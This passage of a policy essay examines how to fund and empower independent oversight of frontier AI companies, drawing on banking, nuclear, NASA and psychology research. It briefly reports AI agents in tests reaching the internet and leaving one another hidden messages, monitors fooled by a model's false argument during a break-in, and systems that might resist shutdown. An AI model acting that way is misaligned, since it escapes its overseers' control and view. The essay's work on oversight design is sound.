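However, having so few customers makes it harder for insurers to spread the risk, and competition may favour those that underestimate it. If five insurers estimate the same uncertain risk, the one with the lowest estimate will usually offer the cheapest policy and win the business. In car insurance, claims would soon show that the price was too low, but AI disasters are rare, so an insurer could charge too little for many years and still look successful.

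Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether safeguards exist. Insurers would therefore need independent verifiers too. Compulsory insurance would not replace those verifiers, but it could give them a better source of funding.

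### Donors and endowments

Philanthropy already pays for some of this work. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits of frontier AI. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

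Donors can fund oversight quickly, without a law or an agreement with a developer. But they may have interests of their own. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could gain if audits became normal. AVERI disclosed these donors, and nothing suggests that they have influenced its work. Still, an evaluator with two years of funding must soon consider who will renew it.

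An endowment would remove that worry because investment income would fund the evaluator, but the endowment would have to be large. If it can safely spend 4 percent of its value each year, an evaluator with UK AISI's annual budget of about $86 million would need $2.15 billion. One with CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would need $250 million.

A government could raise such a sum with a single levy on developers, and once the money was in a private trust, a later government would find it hard to take back. But the income would not grow with the industry, and nobody could easily stop funding an evaluator that had become lazy or incompetent. An endowment therefore seems better suited to a small body that writes standards or rechecks other people's work than to one that has to test every new model.

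### The auditors due by New Year's Eve

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the Accord does not say who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could even hire the firm that helped design the safeguards under review.

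Schellman sells AI audits, as the article discloses. Desai's proposals include minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality. These would probably help established firms like Schellman win business, but that does not make the proposals wrong. Their weakness is that they let each developer choose and pay its auditor. Disclosing this conflict of interest may not be enough, because people who learn of a conflict tend to make too little allowance for it.

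The companies could change this without waiting for Congress. They could pay equal fees to an independent non-profit, which would list qualified firms, exclude any with a conflict of interest and assign one to each company at random. It could set aside part of the money to pay a second firm to repeat some of the tests. A company that has already signed a contract with an auditor could keep that auditor for a year and then have the next one assigned at random.

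## Does a duty to object or a power to stop improve decisions?

Secure funding lets reviewers criticise a developer without fearing for their jobs, but the developer can still ignore them. One remedy is mandated challenge, a rule that a named person or team must argue against a decision before managers make it and must receive an answer. Stop authority goes further by letting somebody halt the decision. Psychology experiments on assigned objectors have had mixed results. The evidence on stop authority comes mostly from industries older than AI. In two bank failures of 2023, supervisors had strong powers but used them late or did not use them fully.

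### "Effective challenge" in American banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they would lose if interest rates rose. In April 2011 two American regulators told banks to subject these models to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the bank to fix them.

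Under the guidance, challengers need the technical competence to criticise the model, the incentive to do so and enough influence to be effective. Their incentives are stronger when they work separately from the model's developers and the bank's pay and culture support their work. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and backing from senior managers.

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) explains why a bank should not leave the job of questioning a model to the people who use it. They know the business well, but they are less likely to question an error that works in their favour, and they concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay. An AI company's product team would have the same weakness. It would probably look much harder for mistakes in a safety test that its model had failed than in one it had passed.

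Regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes challengers with expertise, independence and the standing to bring about changes, but examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for not following it. The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators said they would ask for information about how banks use these systems.

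Both versions rest on the experience of supervisors and banks, and neither offers a test of whether challenge improves decisions.

### Experiments on assigned objectors

The best-known assigned objector is the devil's advocate, an official the Catholic Church appointed from 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In 1983 the Church abolished the traditional role and simplified the rest of the process, and it then created saints much faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as a warning about removing dissent, but the other changes would probably have increased the number of saints anyway.

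Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments on devil's advocates in a 1990 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, everyone read an expert's recommendation before making a forecast or a business decision, and some people also read a critique of it. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that he found people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In a later paper, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk say that past research found a similar benefit from dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan.

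The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned objector works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments. In the first, groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Partitions separated the participants and they communicated by computer, which let the experimenters replace everyone's messages with prepared ones.

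All the participants favoured a low award, below $150,000. In some groups, everyone else appeared to agree. In others, one member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both cases. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the view they already held.

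The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew that they believed what they were saying. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same dissenting comments every time, but the groups received different information about that person:

| What the group knew about the dissenter | Effect on the group's solutions |
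|---|---|
| Sincerely disagreed, and nobody had assigned them a role | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Assigned to object, own view unknown | No such benefit |
| Assigned to object, but agreed with the majority | No such benefit |
| Assigned to object, and also sincerely disagreed | No such benefit |

The last row is the most surprising. The dissenter held the same view and used the same words as the sincere one, but being asked to object was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers concluded in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that role-playing cannot easily reproduce sincere disagreement. This may be because people see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part.

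These findings conflict less with Schwenk's than they seem to. Schwenk's meta-analysis compared an assigned critic with no critic and measured how good people's judgements were. Nemeth's experiments compared assigned critics with sincere ones and measured people's thoughts and ideas. A group can list more solutions and still choose a bad one. Together, the studies suggest that an assigned objector is usually better than none, but a colleague who really disagrees is better still. However, none of the participants had to oppose a manager who controlled their pay.

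Assigned objectors may be most useful when each member of a team knows something the others do not. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the team can identify the best choice only by combining what its members know. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment published in 2013, a devil's advocate helped such teams, within limits. OpenAI was in a similar position when it restarted its tests in July 2026, because the leaders responsible did not know about the agents' message board, although other staff did. An assigned objector would have had a reason to ask other staff what they knew.

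### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its staff formally object to its decisions and has to answer their objections. Employees can use the non-concurrence process to disagree with a draft, or file a differing professional opinion once the agency has settled its position.

Under the NRC (2023) directive, employees should first try to settle a disagreement by talking to their managers. If that fails, experts who did not work on the disputed issue review the objection and report to a senior manager, who must give the objector a decision and explain it. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top career official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors can object but cannot appeal. The directive forbids reprisals and encourages managers to consider rewarding people whose objections prove valuable.

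Staff rarely use either process. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. That could mean that informal conversations settle most disagreements, or that people are afraid to object. An internal study from January 2018 by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both processes for years, suggests that fear is at least part of the reason. Utility Dive reported that employees expected negative consequences if they raised concerns. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, said the agency had a "chilled work environment" (*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 2018). Congress later required the NRC to report on what it had done in response.

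Objections also took too long to resolve. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute over a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of two emergency diesel generators had exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the NRC agreed, and NRC staff formally objected. The NRC later set a goal of deciding such objections in 135 working days, about six months. At that speed, the 62 days would have ended long before the NRC ruled on the objection.

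In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for resolving objections to drafts from 59 working days to between 11 and 15, and its target for objections to settled positions to between 11 and 21. A screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety, and staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials on objections to drafts, the process took an average of 7.5 working days.

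Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many of the objections had little to do with safety and that reviews would be no less thorough. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had also recommended handling objections faster after a workshop with former commissioners and staff. A faster answer also helps objectors because it may arrive while the decision can still change. But two trials are too few to show that reviewers can examine a difficult objection in three weeks, and the NRC made the change under presidential pressure to license reactors faster. Whoever runs the screening tool can also label an awkward objection unimportant.

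An AI developer would need an even shorter deadline for answering objections, and a rule that managers cannot take the disputed step until the objector has an answer. Without that rule, they could release the model first and reply afterwards.

### NASA's second chain of command

After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority. It would control the technical requirements, decide every request for an exception, and be funded by headquarters so that it had no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up, then reorganised it in 2006 into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

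In this system, a programme manager decides how to spend the money and meet the schedule, but can depart from a technical requirement only if the relevant technical authority agrees. If they disagree, each can take the dispute up a separate chain of command. Both chains lead to NASA's administrator, who decides.

The arrangement was soon put to a serious test. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they accepted that the danger was mainly to the shuttle rather than the crew. Discovery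 flew in July and landed safely.

Concluding from the safe landing that Griffin was right would be outcome bias. But the process was much better than the one during Columbia's last flight, when managers cancelled the engineers' request for images of the wing. In 2006 two senior people objected before the launch, and Griffin heard them, gave his reasons and took responsibility.

It is harder to say whether the technical authorities made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing an orbiter, but if the risk had stayed at 2 percent per flight, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been 0.98²², or about 64 percent.

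### Internal audit at an AI developer

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes another way to get bad news past managers. He argues that AI companies should have internal auditors, as most large corporations already do. These auditors are employees, but they report to the board of directors instead of senior management. They check whether the company's risk management works, and usually don't make individual product decisions.

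At OpenAI, for example, internal auditors could have compared the company's monitoring policy with a list of its running tests and found that nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning in the cybersecurity tests. Schuett expects an internal audit department to find weak safeguards, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. The internal teams that six companies agreed to form under the White House Accord could do this work if they report to the board rather than to the managers they check.

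Schuett also notes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether auditors can recognise a bad safeguard. His argument draws on corporate practice elsewhere, not on results from AI companies. Internal auditors are also more likely to overlook the same things as the people they check, because they share an employer and often tools and training.

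### Why two reviewers can miss the same flaw

Suppose two reviewers examine the same models, and each misses 20 percent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss a particular flaw is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But reviewers who use the same tests or learned from the same teacher will tend to miss the same flaws.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same flaws. For two reviewers who each miss a share p of the flaws, the correlation is the extra chance that both miss a flaw, beyond p², divided by its largest possible value, p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

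chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. The two reviewers together miss 12 percent of the flaws, three times as many as they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

| Correlation between mistakes | Flaws both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
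| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws and an outsider with unrelated mistakes misses 40 percent, the two would both miss 8 percent of flaws (0.2 × 0.4). With a colleague as skilled as the first reviewer, but whose mistakes correlate with the first reviewer's at 0.5, that figure would be 12 percent.

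Reviewers increasingly use AI models to do their reading, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. For example, the monitors that would have missed Anthropic's most serious break-in accepted the same false argument as the model they were watching, so a second copy of a monitor would have added almost no protection.

An oversight body can estimate the correlation between two reviewers' misses by planting flaws in known places. If it plants 50 and each reviewer misses ten, including six that both miss, the joint miss rate is 12 percent and the correlation is about 0.5. Fifty flaws give only a rough estimate, but it would be enough to tell a useful second opinion from a repeat of the first. The body could then give the second reviewer different tests, a different AI model or a different employer. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, NASA already requires a separate team, with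 its own managers and budget, to check software that could kill astronauts.

### Two banks whose supervisors saw the problems

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of the bank and published the results that April.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in its management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they issued their first formal finding on it only in November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank collapsed before they did. The review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the dangers as the bank grew and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they found.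 Some supervisors described pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

No one effectively challenged the bank's own models either. When they showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still held the same bonds.

Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed part of the delay on looser policies that predated his time as head of supervision, an explanation that served his own interests. But the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, separately found that supervisors had identified problems but were slow to escalate them. The supervisors had also recorded their findings before the collapse, so the criticism is not all hindsight.

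Credit Suisse had a more active supervisor. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022. These produced 382 demands for action, 113 of them on risks it considered high or critical. It had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. None of this fixed the bank's problems, and over a weekend in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

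FINMA said it had reached the limits of its legal options, and asked for the power to fine banks and hold named managers responsible. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's leaders but also criticised FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA used many of its powers for years but never the strongest one.

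There was a good reason to hesitate, because a regulator that takes away a huge bank's licence may start the panic it wants to prevent. An AI regulator would face a similar problem in recalling a model that hospitals and power companies used every day. It could more easily pause a training run for two weeks, because nobody outside the company would depend on the unfinished model. A power to stop is therefore easiest to use early and for short pauses.

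We cannot estimate from two failures how often supervisors succeed, because the public rarely hears about supervisors' successes. But both cases show that a supervisor can find the right problem and have the legal power to act, but still fail to act in time.

### A proposal for AI companies

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this at frontier AI companies. Every consequential decision would first be given a named owner. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would get a summary. The objectors' names would stay with the supervisor so that junior staff could object safely, but the record would name anyone who overrode a warning.

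The supervisor would be an independent team inside the company, with money from a pooled fund. Embedded evaluators would have the same access, but this team could also halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment

A concern would go first to a senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the chief executive could not have them fired.

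Finally, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months, and one team needs four months to review each finished model. After a year, the developer would have finished four models and the team would have reviewed two. After three years, the numbers would be twelve and eight, so more and more models would be in use before their reviews were finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt".

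The two times serve as a warning that checking is falling behind. They do not measure a review's quality, since a team can spend months on the wrong tests. A separate rule, written beforehand, would state what the company must finish before it takes the next step.

For now, the proposal asks companies only to publish who holds each power, the two times and the rule. Contracts would give the supervisor its power to stop, and laws would eventually make the arrangement permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues are frank about the limits:

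- A company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract, restructure or move the work abroad.
- A company that accepted stops alone would fall behind its rivals, so the stops should begin only when enough companies have signed.
- The supervisor would still need the company's help to understand what it saw, and many qualified people have worked for a developer or will.
- People who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend.
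- Nobody can stop a system that acts faster than people can respond, or one that successfully resists shutdown.

They also leave open what evidence would justify a stop, how long it should last and how a company could appeal. Those details would decide most real disputes. The proposal draws on fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision, which its authors call "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

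### Triggers fixed in advance

Supervisors at both banks had to decide, case by case, when a problem was serious enough for strong action. Agreeing on a trigger in advance removes some of that burden. The trigger specifies a measurement, a limit and what happens when somebody crosses the limit.

American stock exchanges normally stop trading automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide during a panic whether the fall was bad enough to stop trading.

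OpenAI's new rule on pausing after the most severe alerts works in a similar way. A condition for restarting would also have helped in July. Before any test resumed, OpenAI could have required a second team to confirm that agents could no longer reach the internet or leave one another messages. The agents soon did both again.

A trigger for regulatory action is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. Since 1991 American law has required regulators to take stronger action as a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Silicon Valley Bank stayed above those levels until shortly before it failed, because the rules let it leave the losses on its bonds out of the calculation. An AI trigger based on computing power could fail in the same way if a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with less of it.

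A badly chosen limit can also cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if they fell 7 percent. The rule closed them twice in its first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance. Regulators then suspended it. A developer that saw its next model approaching a limit might similarly hurry to release it before the test.

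Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that triggers still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the measurement, take it and decide whether the result counts. Triggers help because people make most of those choices before they know which model and how much money are at stake.

### Gaming, needless stops and empty dissent

Companies will try to stay within any limit that costs them money. Silicon Valley Bank did so by changing an assumption. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. An AI developer could split a large training run into smaller ones, or start counting late when it reports how long a model took to build. To make this harder, the supervisor should keep the original logs, check a sample of decisions and publish every change to how anyone counts.

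Needless stops are harder to avoid, because a reviewer who catches more dangerous models will usually stop more harmless ones too. Suppose two reviewers can each halt a release, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of harmless models. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop almost 10 percent of harmless models (1 − 0.95²). Independence helps them catch more flaws, but it also increases the number of harmless models they stop.

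Whether that is too many depends on how much a pause costs and how much harm it prevents. If a two-week pause costs $100 million and a justified one prevents $5 billion of harm, pauses pay for themselves on average as long as at least one in 50 is justified. The case for pausing is much weaker if a pause lasts a year or delays a useful medicine. A sensible compromise, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest, is to let a supervisor impose a short emergency stop that only an outside body can extend.

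Dissent can also become a ritual. If a company requires someone to object at every meeting, colleagues will soon learn to hear the objection and ignore it. Nemeth's experiments suggest that even a sincere objector has less influence once the others know the role was assigned.

Putting the duty on the decision-maker may work better. Before a release meeting, every reviewer could privately write down whether they would approve the model and what worries them most. The decision-maker would then have to answer the most serious worry in writing before going ahead. Reviewers would only have to raise objections they actually held. If every reviewer approved, the company could ask an outsider to examine the model with different tests before concluding that there were no problems to find.
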